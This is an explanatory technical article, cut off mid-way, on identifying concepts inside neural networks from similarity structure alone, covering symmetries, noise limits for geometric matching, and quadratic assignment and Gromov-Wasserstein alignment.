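# Identifying concepts inside neural networks from relational structure alone

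## What does it mean to identify a concept from its relations alone?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A network that can tell cats from airplanes must encode that distinction somewhere in those numbers, but the numbers aren't labeled. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, try to determine what the numbers represent, mostly by giving the network inputs whose meaning they already know and watching which numbers change. Identifying a concept from its relations alone means ignoring what the inputs were and using only how similar the network's internal states are to one another to work out which state stands for which concept.

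### From activity to a table of similarities

When a network processes an input, every unit in a given layer takes some value. The network's representation of the input is the list of those values, or vector. A layer with 768 units therefore represents each input as a point in a 768-dimensional space. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes brain regions the same way, with neurons as the dimensions and a pattern of activity as a point. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word, text or image, and a model's embedding space is made up of all its possible embeddings. According to *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a good text model places texts with similar meanings close together.

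The coordinates mean little outside the network that produced them. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network from scratch several times on images of handwritten digits. Each run placed the digits at different coordinates, but the distances between them stayed roughly the same. The whole subject builds on this observation that chance in training affects positions much more than relations.

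The usual measure of relation is cosine similarity. Multiply two vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

Take an invented network with only two units, which represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (12, 5), a bird as (3, 4) and an airplane as (0, 1). For dog and bird, the sum of products is 12×3 + 5×4 = 56 and the lengths are 13 and 5, so the similarity is 56/65, or 0.86. Doing this for every pair gives the similarity matrix:

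| | cat | dog | bird | airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| **dog** | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| **bird** | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| **airplane** | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(A table of plain inner products, the sums of products before the division, is a Gram matrix. Not much hangs on the choice between inner products and distances. *Representational models*, a methods paper for brain imaging, gives the conversion: up to a scaling factor, the squared distance between items $i$ and $k$ is $G_{ii} - 2G_{ik} + G_{kk}$.)

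Now delete the names and shuffle the order:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| **B** | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| **C** | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| **D** | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The table still shows that B and D are the closest pair, that B and C have nothing in common, and that C is the least like the rest. It no longer contains the words or the coordinates. The coordinates can't be recovered from it, because rotating all four vectors by the same angle or reflecting them in a mirror leaves the table unchanged. Nothing in the table connects it to animals or aircraft, and the same six numbers could describe the similarities among four wines.

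To recover the names, we need a second table that still has its names, as a reference. Suppose another network, with labels, gives cat–dog 0.90, dog–bird 0.75, bird–airplane 0.60, cat–bird 0.55, dog–airplane 0.30 and cat–airplane 0.10. There are 24 ways to assign the four names to A, B, C and D. We score each by summing the squared differences between the two tables over the six pairs, and choose the assignment with the lowest score. Here that is the correct one, which scores 0.07. The next lowest scores 0.25 and gets every name wrong, swapping cat with airplane and dog with bird. With a noisier reference, this wrong assignment could score lowest. And if the unnamed table had an exact symmetry, meaning that its items could be relabelled without changing any relation, different assignments would have the same score whatever reference we used.

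### Other ways to name a feature

In interpretability, a feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that researchers take to stand for one property of the input. They commonly identify that property in one of three ways. They can collect labelled examples and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activity. They can also look through the inputs that activate the feature most and describe what those inputs share. Lässig (2026) points out in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* that neuroscientists have long done this with single cells, counting a cell in visual cortex as a detector of vertical gratings because it responds to them. Or researchers can turn the feature up or down and see how the network's output changes. All three methods depend on a label, input or output that a person can already interpret.

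Sometimes nobody has labels for the concept they want to find. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argue that human supervision may become less effective as models take on more complex domains, and that in some settings nobody can provide it. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a research team on the forum LessWrong, gives a more specific example. Suppose we had good reason to think that a model assigns utilities to outcomes, but no one knew what the utilities were. Nobody could train a probe without those labels, but one might still search the model's activity for something that behaves as utilities must.

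The other reason to search by relations instead of labels is that labels may impose human categories on the model. A probe trained on people's judgements of honesty returns whatever direction best fits those judgements, whether or not the model uses the same categories. Hänni hopes that a search by relations would need fewer assumptions about the model's thinking. That seems right, but it would still need some. If the reference structure is a table of human similarity ratings, it also contains human categories, though they are less visible.

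### Second-order isomorphism

The idea comes from psychology. Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, in a 1970 paper on the internal representation of shapes, took up the old puzzle of how a mental state could resemble the thing it represents. Nobody expects the brain state for a square to be square. Shepard and Chipman proposed to look for the resemblance one level up: whatever the state for a square is like, it should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. They called this a second-order isomorphism. An isomorphism is a correspondence that preserves structure, and here it holds between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. (Structuralist philosophers go further and argue that a state's place in such a web of relations is what gives it its content.)

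Neuroscientists turned the proposal into a routine measurement. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computer models of vision against brain scans, but nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which point in a scan. The same problem arises when comparing the brains of two people, or of a person and a monkey. They therefore compared the dissimilarities between activity patterns rather than the patterns themselves, which avoids having to pair units with neurons. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe the procedure, the researcher records the activity pattern that each stimulus evokes in a brain region, tabulates how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli (often as one minus their correlation), and then correlates this table with one computed in the same way from a model, another brain or people's judgements.

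Representational similarity analysis still requires someone to pair the stimuli. Row 17 of both tables must belong to the same photograph, or the correlation between the tables is meaningless. The method avoids having to match units across the two systems, but it relies on knowing which items match, which is the problem at issue here.

### Five versions of the problem

"Relations alone" can describe different tasks, depending on what the researcher is allowed to know beforehand. Five of them follow, roughly from easiest to hardest.

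When all the pairs are known, the only task is to compare the two structures. Representational similarity analysis, as just described, measures how much they resemble each other but doesn't identify anything. Its test for chance correlations also suggests a way to approach the harder tasks. Researchers shuffle the stimulus labels of one table many times and see how high the correlation gets by chance. Someone who had lost the labels could search the same shuffles for the one that gives the highest correlation.

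Next, suppose that only a few pairs are known. These known items are anchors, and they can locate everything else. Moschella and colleagues replace each vector $x$ with its list of similarities to the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

$$r(x) = (\cos(x,a_1), \dots, \cos(x,a_k))$$

They call this list a relative representation. With cat and airplane as anchors in the toy network, the bird becomes (0.60, 0.80) and the dog (0.92, 0.38). In the labelled network the bird is (0.55, 0.60) and the dog (0.90, 0.30), so each is easy to recognise. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, compares the anchors to landmarks on a map, where distances to enough well-spread landmarks fix a position. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a whole space leaves the lists unchanged, but shifting it changes them. The method therefore relies on the spaces being roughly centred, which common normalisation steps in networks tend to ensure.

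Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which came from different training data and shared about 20,000 words. In the original coordinates, the two vectors for the same word were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.01. After conversion with 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average was 0.86. A word's nearest counterpart in the other space was usually the word itself. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right word always comes first, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. The finer structure agreed less well. The sets of a word's ten nearest neighbours had an average overlap score of only 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 means identical sets. The outside information used here was the 300 word pairs, which were supplied by hand.

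Without anchors, the task is to match the items in two structures that contain the same items, when no pair is known. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried this with images and text. For each class, such as cats, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures and, separately, a language model's embeddings of many descriptions. They then built a similarity matrix from each set of averages and looked for the reordering of one matrix that brings it closest to the other. To check that the correct pairing would produce a close match, they took a set of correctly paired photographs and captions and shuffled a growing share of the pairs. Agreement between the matrices fell steadily as the shuffling increased. The correct pairing therefore tends to score well, but it is hard to find because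 the number of possible orderings grows so quickly, from 24 for four items to 3,628,800 for ten.

No one supplies a pair in this version, but the researcher still knows that both sides cover the same classes, and someone must have sorted the pictures into classes to compute the averages. The names come from the text side. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) also relies on known labels. Lässig shuffled the ten output neurons of networks trained to read handwritten digits, and recovered which neuron stood for which digit from the cosine similarities among their connection weights. With one training method the recovery was perfect. The paper attributes this to relational structure alone, but the recovery also used a reference matrix averaged from five other networks whose neurons had known labels. In the same author's later work on mouse neurons, a trained decoder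 receives only a table of correlations, but the decoder itself serves as the reference because it learned from labelled neurons.

Translation, unlike matching, does not assume that the two sides share any items. Jha and colleagues imagine an attacker who obtains a database of text embeddings from an unknown model but has neither the texts nor access to the model. With no list of candidates to match against, the attacker needs a map that sends any vector in the unknown space to the place where a known model would have put the same text. As Dar notes, words form a closed vocabulary, while sentences are more like scattered draws from an infinite one. The set-up still assumes that the attacker can query a second model at will and knows that the hidden items are texts in, say, English. It also helps if the two collections are about similar things. In the main experiments of Jha and colleagues,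 the collections were very similar because they were separate samples of a million passages each from one dataset of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

The last version replaces the second network with a description of how the concept should behave. Burns and colleagues looked for truth inside language models this way. They took yes-or-no questions, wrote out each one with the answer "Yes" and again with the answer "No", and recorded the model's representation of both. Then they searched for a direction in the activity that assigned the two versions probabilities adding up to one, with a penalty for probabilities near one half. The search used no labels. In place of a reference structure, it relied on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and on the researchers' knowledge of which sentences negate each other. The condition holds equally well if "true" and "false"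 are swapped throughout, so the search does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this in principle, using statements joined by "and", but in their evaluations they scored the answers both ways and kept the better result.

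## When do relations fix identity, and when do symmetries prevent it?

The rule that Burns and colleagues used works equally well if truth and falsehood are swapped, so neither more data nor a better search would tell them apart. The same problem arises in any structure whose items can be rearranged without changing the relations between them, and a little algebra shows exactly how much ambiguity remains.

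### Isomorphisms, automorphisms and orbits

A relational structure is a finite set of items with a number $r(i,j)$ for every pair, such as a distance. An isomorphism from one structure to another, whose relations are $r'$, is a one-to-one pairing $f$ of their items that preserves every relation, so that $r'(f(i), f(j)) = r(i,j)$ for all $i$ and $j$. An automorphism, or symmetry, is an isomorphism from a structure to itself. The orbit of an item is the set of all items that some automorphism sends it to. It includes the item itself, because leaving every item in place is an automorphism.

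Relations identify an item only up to its orbit. Let $t$ be the true pairing of an unlabelled structure with a reference structure, and suppose that $t$ preserves all relations exactly. If $g$ is an automorphism of the reference, then applying $t$ and then $g$ also preserves all relations. So $g(t(u))$ fits the relations as well as $t(u)$, the true counterpart of $u$, and varying $g$ gives the whole orbit of $t(u)$. Any other pairing $s$ that preserves the relations also matches $u$ to an item in this orbit, because undoing $t$ and then applying $s$ is an automorphism of the reference that sends $t(u)$ to $s(u)$.

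Suppose, for example, that A is at distance 2 from both B and C, and that B and C are at distance 1 from each other. The only symmetry, apart from leaving everything in place, swaps B and C, so the orbits are {A} and {B, C}. Someone given an unlabelled copy of this triangle can identify A, because it lies opposite the short side, but can only guess which of the other two is B. Adding a fourth item closer to B than to C would make them distinguishable.

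### Noise can do the same damage

Measured similarities almost never have an exact symmetry. Suppose the reference has AB = 2.0, AC = 2.1 and BC = 1. In principle every item is now identifiable. A second model represents the same three concepts, with a little noise, at AB = 2.15, AC = 2.0 and BC = 1. The true pairing has a squared error of

$$(2.15-2.0)^2 + (2.0-2.1)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0.0325.$$

Wrongly swapping B and C compares 2.15 with 2.1 and 2.0 with 2.0. This gives a squared error of 0.0025, one-thirteenth of the error for the correct matching.

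Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of the reference's two long sides, and $a'$ and $b'$ the corresponding lengths in the second model. The error of the true pairing minus the error of the swap is $-2(a-b)(a'-b')$. The swap therefore has the lower error whenever the longer side in the reference is the shorter one in the second model, and even a perfect search then returns the wrong answer. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, very little noise can reverse their order.

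How well a network does its task is a poor guide to whether its relations single out its concepts, as the digit networks that Lässig shuffled show. The perfect recovery came from networks trained with dropout, which switches off some units at random during training. Networks trained without it recognized digits about as well, but matching identified only 38% of their output neurons, compared with 10% for guessing. In one ordinary network that Lässig examined in detail, the true arrangement fit only slightly better than many of the 3.6 million others.

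### Eight items on a circle

Suppose we remove the names from the eight points of the compass, which are equally spaced on a circle. Eight rotations (counting the one that moves nothing) and eight reflections preserve every distance, so the structure has 16 symmetries. The distances therefore rule out all but 16 of the 8! = 40,320 ways to put the names back. But any point can still be north, because all eight are in one orbit, meaning that some symmetry carries any point to any other.

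Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, accounts for both facts. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as the conditional entropy of its possible interpretations $I$ given the representation $R$:

$$H(I \mid R) = -\sum_r p(r) \sum_i p(i \mid r)\,\log_2 p(i \mid r)$$

When $k$ equally likely interpretations remain, the remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 k$ bits. For the compass, if $I$ is the whole labelling, the distances reduce the uncertainty from 15.3 bits to 4. If $I$ is the name of one chosen item, the distances leave the uncertainty at 3 bits. Lässig also uses a normalised score, one minus the ratio of remaining to maximum entropy. By that score, the relations remove 74% of the ambiguity about the whole labelling and none about any single item, so an ambiguity figure means little unless $I$ is specified.

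Identifying two items using outside information removes the remaining 4 bits of uncertainty. Learning which item is north removes 3 bits and also identifies south. The other six names could still run clockwise or anticlockwise, and learning which item any one of them belongs to removes the last bit.

Uneven spacing within the circle can also break its symmetry. If two neighbours move closer together, the circle no longer has any rotational symmetry, and the only remaining symmetry is the reflection that swaps those two. Shortening another gap by a different amount removes that reflection too, unless the gap is directly opposite the first. Lässig found that in mouse visual cortex, the relations among neurons preferring different orientations nearly form a perfect circle, and that only a departure from it fixes which orientation is which.

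### Rotations, mirror images and sign flips

Embedding spaces also have continuous symmetries. Training usually ignores a space's orientation, as Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*. This is harmless in itself for matching items, but it matters for translation, where the two spaces share no items and their relative orientation must be inferred from the overall shapes of their point clouds.

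If a cloud of points has the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread in every direction, its density can't identify the correct rotation, because every rotation leaves the density unchanged. A finite set of items shared by two clouds can. The correct rotation must place the points of one cloud onto the points of the other, and if the points are randomly scattered, only one rotation does so. This works even when the density is perfectly symmetric, because the particular points are not.

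Unequal spread removes most of the freedom. If two clouds are each longest in one direction, second longest in another and so on, we can match their axes in order of length, but each axis can still point either way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*, note that without noise this leaves one choice of sign per dimension, or $2^d$ combinations (16 in four dimensions and 1,024 in ten). A Gaussian cloud centred at zero keeps all of these flips as symmetries however much it is stretched, because its density is the same in both directions along each axis. We can choose the signs from shape alone only if the cloud is lopsided, for example if it is denser at one end of an axis or has a cluster on one side with no counterpart on the other.

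When the items are shared, one can find the best pairing under each combination of signs and keep the best overall. Wang and colleagues did this in simulations with 200 points in four dimensions. The error stayed near zero until the noise passed a certain level, as it did for a method given the coordinates.

Reflections, like rotations, leave all distances unchanged. The measure that *An in depth look at the Procrustes-Wasserstein distance* (2025) analyses treats two point clouds as the same if they differ only by a relabelling and a rotation, a reflection or both, so a left glove and a right glove count as one shape. Items can still be matched despite the reflection if the structure differs from its own mirror image, as the thumb of one glove matches the thumb of the other. But if a reflection maps the structure onto itself and swaps some items, distances alone can't distinguish those items.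 This might happen with a set of opposites such as hot and cold, or early and late.

### Symmetry is rare in large random structures

A graph, the simplest relational structure, is a set of points, called vertices, any two of which may be joined by an edge. Erdős and Rényi (1963), in *Asymmetric Graphs*, asked how many edges must be added or deleted to give a graph a symmetry. Every graph with two to five vertices already has one, but some graphs with six vertices do not. If a graph on $n$ vertices is chosen at random, with every graph equally likely, then for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that $\tfrac{n}{2}(1-\varepsilon)$ changes are enough to create a symmetry tends to zero as $n$ grows. Almost all large graphs therefore have no symmetry, and it takes about $n/2$ changes to give them one.

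Without noise, the relations in a large random graph nearly always identify every vertex, and the identification is easy to compute. Babai, Erdős and Selkow (1980) proved in *Random Graph Isomorphism* that an algorithm they call "extremely naive" works on almost all graphs, in time proportional to the size of the input. It works because the best-connected vertices all have different numbers of edges, so counting edges is enough to tell them apart.

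But a distance of $n/2$ changes is small. A graph with 1,000 vertices has 499,500 possible edges, and Erdős and Rényi proved that any such graph can be made symmetric by changing at most 499 of them, about one in a thousand. Their proof takes two vertices and deletes every edge that connects just one of them to a third vertex. The two then have the same other neighbours, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. Averaging over all pairs shows that some pair needs no more than $(n-1)/2$ deletions. Even a graph with no symmetry is therefore close to one in which two vertices are interchangeable.

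### How much noise can a matching survive?

For noisy data, mathematicians study a model in which the correct matching is known by construction. They scatter $n$ points at random in $d$ dimensions, copy each point, add random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the copy, and shuffle the copies. They then ask when any method could match the copies to the originals.

Kunisky and Niles-Weed (2021), in *Strong recovery of geometric planted matchings*, analysed an easier version than the one this subject needs, since both clouds are visible in the same coordinates. Their argument does explain where the limits come from. Take two points at distance $D$. Exchanging their copies fits at least as well as the truth when the noise along the line between them is large enough, and this has probability

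$$P\!\left(g \ge \frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $g$ is a standard normal variable. For points $4\sigma$ apart the probability is about 0.2%. It is 8% at $2\sigma$ and 24% at $\sigma$. Averaged over random pairs in a Gaussian cloud, it is at most $(1+\sigma^{-2})^{-d/2}$, or roughly $\sigma^d$ when the noise is small. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the number of harmful swaps is on the order of $n^2\sigma^d$. This falls below one when $\sigma$ is below $n^{-2/d}$, and below $n$ when $\sigma$ is below $n^{-1/d}$. Kunisky and Niles-Weed showed that while errors remain a small share of the items, most of them are indeed swaps of two.

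Wang and colleagues then removed the coordinates. Their theorem makes the following assumptions. The points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, and the copies are $Y_i = X_{\pi(i)} + \sigma Z_i$, where $\pi$ is an unknown shuffle and the $Z_i$ are independent standard Gaussian noise. The dimension is small compared with $\log n$. The observer sees only the inner products within each cloud, or only the squared distances. Under these conditions:

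- If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $n^{-2/d}$, there is a method that recovers the entire shuffle with probability approaching one as $n$ grows.
- If $\sigma$ is much smaller than $n^{-1/d}$, the same method recovers all but a vanishing fraction of it.

They also proved that no method can do essentially better, even if it uses the coordinates. In this setting, then, the relations alone work almost as well as the coordinates. This is because the distances determine each cloud completely except for its position and orientation, and in low dimensions an orientation is only a few numbers to estimate from thousands of points.

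The two limits look like this for a few sizes:

| Points | Dimensions | Limit for a perfect match, $n^{-2/d}$ | Limit for a nearly perfect match, $n^{-1/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

The theorem shows how these limits scale but doesn't give their exact values. Adding points makes matching harder because the points are closer together, while adding dimensions makes it easier because they can spread out.

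Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where matching can tolerate far more noise. For $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, the noise variance is naturally written as $\sigma^2 = d/(b\log n)$, where a larger $b$ means less noise. When the coordinates are visible, Kunisky and Niles-Weed proved that matching is perfect for $b$ above 4. They conjectured that below 4 the best-fitting pairing would get a fixed share of the items wrong. Later work, which Wee, Yang and colleagues (2026) review in *Geometric planted matchings in high dimensions*, found instead that the share of errors stays near zero down to $b = 2$. Wee and colleagues showed that below 2 no method recovers any fixed share of the pairs, however small. Since distances and inner products contain no more information than coordinates, this limit applies to relational data too. For 1,000 points in 768 dimensions, $b = 2$ corresponds to noise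 about seven times as large as the signal in each coordinate.

That number is much too generous for real embeddings because it is based on equal spread in all 768 directions. *Geometric planted matchings beyond the Gaussian model* (2024) suggests that when spread is uneven, an "effective dimension" replaces the actual one. A cloud that varies mostly along twenty directions should behave more like one with twenty dimensions.

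### Why concepts are harder than random points

The theorems above assume that items fall independently across the space, but concepts cluster in families, such as dog breeds, days of the week and near-synonyms. Two breeds of terrier may lie much closer together than any two of a thousand random points would, and the probability of a harmful swap depends on the distance between them.

Collier and Dalalyan (2013), in *Minimax rates in permutation estimation for feature matching*, dropped the assumption of a random cloud and let the items lie anywhere. They asked how far apart the two closest items must be if a method is to recover the whole pairing reliably in every such arrangement. Up to a constant factor, the answer is

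$$\sigma \cdot \max\!\left(\sqrt{\log n},\ (d \log n)^{1/4}\right).$$

With 1,000 items in 768 dimensions, the second term is larger, at about 8.5, so the closest pair must be several noise widths apart. Simple greedy matching achieves this rate, and below it no method works for all arrangements. This again assumes shared coordinates, so relations alone can't do better. A random cloud meets the condition easily in high dimensions, where its points are typically about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, or 39 here. But extra dimensions don't help separate two terriers that differ along only one or two of them.

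A match can be useful even when some of its pairs are wrong. Even and colleagues score a matching by how far each chosen point lies from the right one, instead of counting exact hits. In low dimensions they found a wide range of noise in which recovering the exact pairing is impossible but the chosen points lie close to the right ones. This requires the noise level $\sigma$ to be much smaller than $1/\sqrt{d}$, which does not depend on the number of points. For a million points in four dimensions, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.5, while the corresponding figure for nearly exact matching is 0.03. In high-dimensional random clouds the two scores agree, because no point has close neighbours to be confused with. Real concepts do have close neighbours, so a match will probably identify a terrier as a dog more reliably than it identifies the breed.

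The success of matching therefore depends heavily on which concepts are in the set. Schnaus and colleagues found that the accuracy of matching images to text varied significantly with the choice of categories, and they developed a way to select subsets that were likely to be matched successfully. High accuracy on well-separated classes is weak evidence that matching will work on a set full of near-duplicates.

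### Three kinds of failure

A matching can be wrong because there is no unique answer, because a false answer fits better than the true one, or because the search missed a true answer that fits best. On a benchmark with known pairs, comparing the mismatch of the returned pairing with that of the true pairing easily distinguishes these causes. If the two are exactly equal, the cause is a symmetry. If the returned pairing has the lower mismatch, a false answer fits the data better than the true one. If it has the higher mismatch, the search stopped before finding a better pairing. Without known pairs, this comparison is impossible, and a low mismatch doesn't prove that the match is correct. The best available warning sign is a set of very different pairings that all fit about equally well.

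Resolving a true symmetry requires an anchor, or another item or relation that distinguishes the interchangeable items. Cleaner measurements of the same relations don't help. When noise favours a false answer, reducing the noise helps, and more copies can also help. Wee and colleagues studied several noisy copies of the same points in shared coordinates. They proved that for $b$ between 1.5 and 2, two copies reveal nothing about the pairing, but with a third, a fast algorithm can recover nearly all of it. The third copy helps because a match between the first two must also agree with their matches to the third. Their theorem doesn't establish whether a third model would give the same benefit when only relations are available.

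A failed search calls for a better algorithm or more computing time, but sometimes neither is available. Finding the reordering that brings two similarity matrices closest is intractable in the worst case, and Schnaus and colleagues found that even a commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 items. Random high-dimensional point clouds are somewhat easier to match. In *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts*, Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026) studied two clouds whose corresponding points have correlation $\rho$, with an unknown rotation between the clouds, which is equivalent to seeing only their Gram matrices. Their algorithm recovers the whole pairing if $\rho^2$ exceeds about 0.58, and it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the number of points. They also proved that with unlimited computing time the pairing can be recovered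 at correlations that shrink towards zero as the number of points and dimensions grows.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I*, closed part of that gap. In a similar model, their polynomial-time algorithm succeeds at every fixed positive correlation, even when its only input is whether each pair's similarity exceeds a threshold. It can still be far too slow to use, because it tries every way of guessing a small number $K$ of starting pairs. By their rough calculation, $K$ must exceed $r^{-4}$, where $r$ is the correlation between corresponding relations. At $r = 0.5$, that means 17 starting pairs and a running time of around $n^{19}$, or $10^{57}$ steps for a thousand items. Huang and colleagues also give evidence, though not a proof, that the gap never closes completely. At weak enough correlations, the relations would then determine the right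 answer, but no efficient algorithm could find it.

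## How can two structures be matched when no pairs are known?

The algorithm of Huang and colleagues has a proven guarantee but would take far too long on a thousand items. The methods used in practice lack that guarantee. Some search directly for a pairing that preserves the distances between items, while others search for a rotation that aligns one set of vectors with the other. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested both approaches at scale by translating words between languages without a dictionary.

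### The quadratic assignment problem

Suppose a labelled model places cat and dog at distance 2, cat and car at 5, and dog and car at 6. A second model has three unnamed items p, q and r, with pq = 5.8, pr = 2.1 and qr = 5.2. There are six ways to pair them with the names. The cost of each is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding distances:

| cat | dog | car | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
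| r | p | q | 0.09 |
| p | r | q | 1.29 |
| r | q | p | 18.69 |
| p | q | r | 23.49 |
| q | r | p | 26.09 |
| q | p | r | 29.69 |

In general, let $X_{ik}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $k$ in the first structure and $Y_{jl}$ the distance between items $j$ and $l$ in the second. A permutation $\pi$ pairs each item $i$ with an item $\pi(i)$. The quadratic assignment problem is to find

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i<k} \left(X_{ik} - Y_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}\right)^2.$$

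We can write the permutation as a table $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ is paired with $j$ and 0 otherwise, with a single 1 in every row and column. The total mismatch is then half of $\sum_{ijkl} (X_{ik} - Y_{jl})^2 P_{ij} P_{kl}$. The problem is called quadratic because every term in this sum multiplies two entries of $P$. This means we can't tell whether r is a good choice for the cat until we know which item is the dog. If each pairing contributed a fixed amount, the problem would be linear, and standard methods would solve it exactly in roughly $n^3$ steps. The quadratic problem is NP-hard, which is the formal name for the worst-case difficulty described earlier.

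If we expand the square, the $X_{ik}^2$ and $Y_{jl}^2$ terms add up to the same total under every pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of products $X_{ik}Y_{\pi(i)\pi(k)}$. In the example, this sum is 2×2.1 + 5×5.2 + 6×5.8 = 65.0 for the best pairing and 64.4 for the second best.

Schnaus and colleagues used this product form to save memory in a solver based on the older Hahn-Grant algorithm. The solver works through a series of linear problems to raise a lower bound on the mismatch score of every possible pairing. If the bound reaches the score of a pairing already found, no other pairing can fit better. Most methods in this section never provide this guarantee, but the solver's running time grows as $n^5$.

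### Soft couplings and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Instead of jumping between permutations, we can let an item be matched partly with several others. Give each item in the first structure a weight $a_i$ and each item in the second a weight $b_j$, with both sets of weights adding up to 1. Usually all the weights are equal. A coupling $\Gamma$ is a table of non-negative numbers in which $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the share of weight that goes from $i$ to $j$. Each row must add up to $a_i$ and each column to $b_j$. The Gromov-Wasserstein objective is the quadratic assignment cost with this soft table in place of the hard one:

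$$GW(X,Y) = \min_{\Gamma} \sum_{i,j,k,l} (X_{ik} - Y_{jl})^2\, \Gamma_{ij}\, \Gamma_{kl}.$$

A permutation is the special case in which all of each item's weight goes to one partner. In the example, the correct pairing scores 0.02, because 0.09 is counted twice, once for each order of the two items, and the sum is divided by nine. Weighted matching also works when the two structures have different numbers of items, which a permutation doesn't allow. The square root of the minimum score is a true distance between structures, and it is zero exactly when some correspondence preserves every internal distance.

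Softening the problem allows gradual improvement, but the problem is still hard. The correct pairing scores 0.02, and the runner-up, which swaps cat and dog, scores 0.29. An equal mixture of the two scores 1.09, which is worse than either. A convex (bowl-shaped) objective would never score a mixture higher than both of the pairings it combines. This objective has a ridge between the two pairings, and a search that only goes downhill can't cross it.

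### Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein, step by step

The standard algorithm, which Gabriel Peyré and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces the quadratic problem with a series of linear ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, applied it to vocabularies. It works as follows:

1. Start with $\Gamma_{ij} = a_i b_j$, which matches every item equally with every other.
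2. Hold the coupling fixed and compute a cost for each possible pair, $D_{ij} = \sum_{k,l} (X_{ik} - Y_{jl})^2\,\Gamma_{kl}$. This is the average distortion that would result from pairing $i$ with $j$ if everything else stayed as it is.
3. Find the coupling that minimises $\sum_{ij} D_{ij}\Gamma_{ij} - \lambda H(\Gamma)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the coupling and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favour spread-out couplings.
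4. Return to step 2 with the new coupling, and stop when it no longer changes.

Step 3 has a convenient solution. Set $K_{ij} = e^{-D_{ij}/\lambda}$, so that cheap pairs get large entries. Then rescale the rows so that they have the right sums, rescale the columns, and repeat:

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\sum_j K_{ij} v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{b_j}{\sum_i K_{ij} u_i}.$$

These are the Sinkhorn iterations. They settle quickly, and the coupling is $\Gamma_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j$.

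On the toy example with $\lambda = 0.1$, two rounds are enough. In the first round, everything is matched equally, so only each item's total distance to the others affects the pairing. The totals are 7 for cat, 8 for dog and 11 for car, against 7.3 for r, 7.9 for p and 11.0 for q. The new coupling sends nearly all of car's weight to q, but only 66% of cat's to r and 66% of dog's to p. In the second round, the algorithm can use the match between car and q. Cat is closer to car than dog is, and r is closer to q than p is, so the shares for cat to r and dog to p both rise above 99.99%.

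Computed directly, step 2 takes on the order of $n^4$ steps, because it adds up $n^2$ terms for each of $n^2$ pairs. Expanding the square turns it into matrix multiplications that take on the order of $n^3$ steps. Memory is often the tighter limit, because each table has $n^2$ entries, or 400 million for 20,000 words. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could fit at most 20,000 words on the personal computer they used, so they matched that many, fitted a rotation to the result, and used it to place the remaining words.

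Lowering $\lambda$ sharpens the coupling but makes the search slower and harder. In a test on English and Russian, reducing it from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ raised the share of correct translations from 26% to 45%.

### Why the starting point matters

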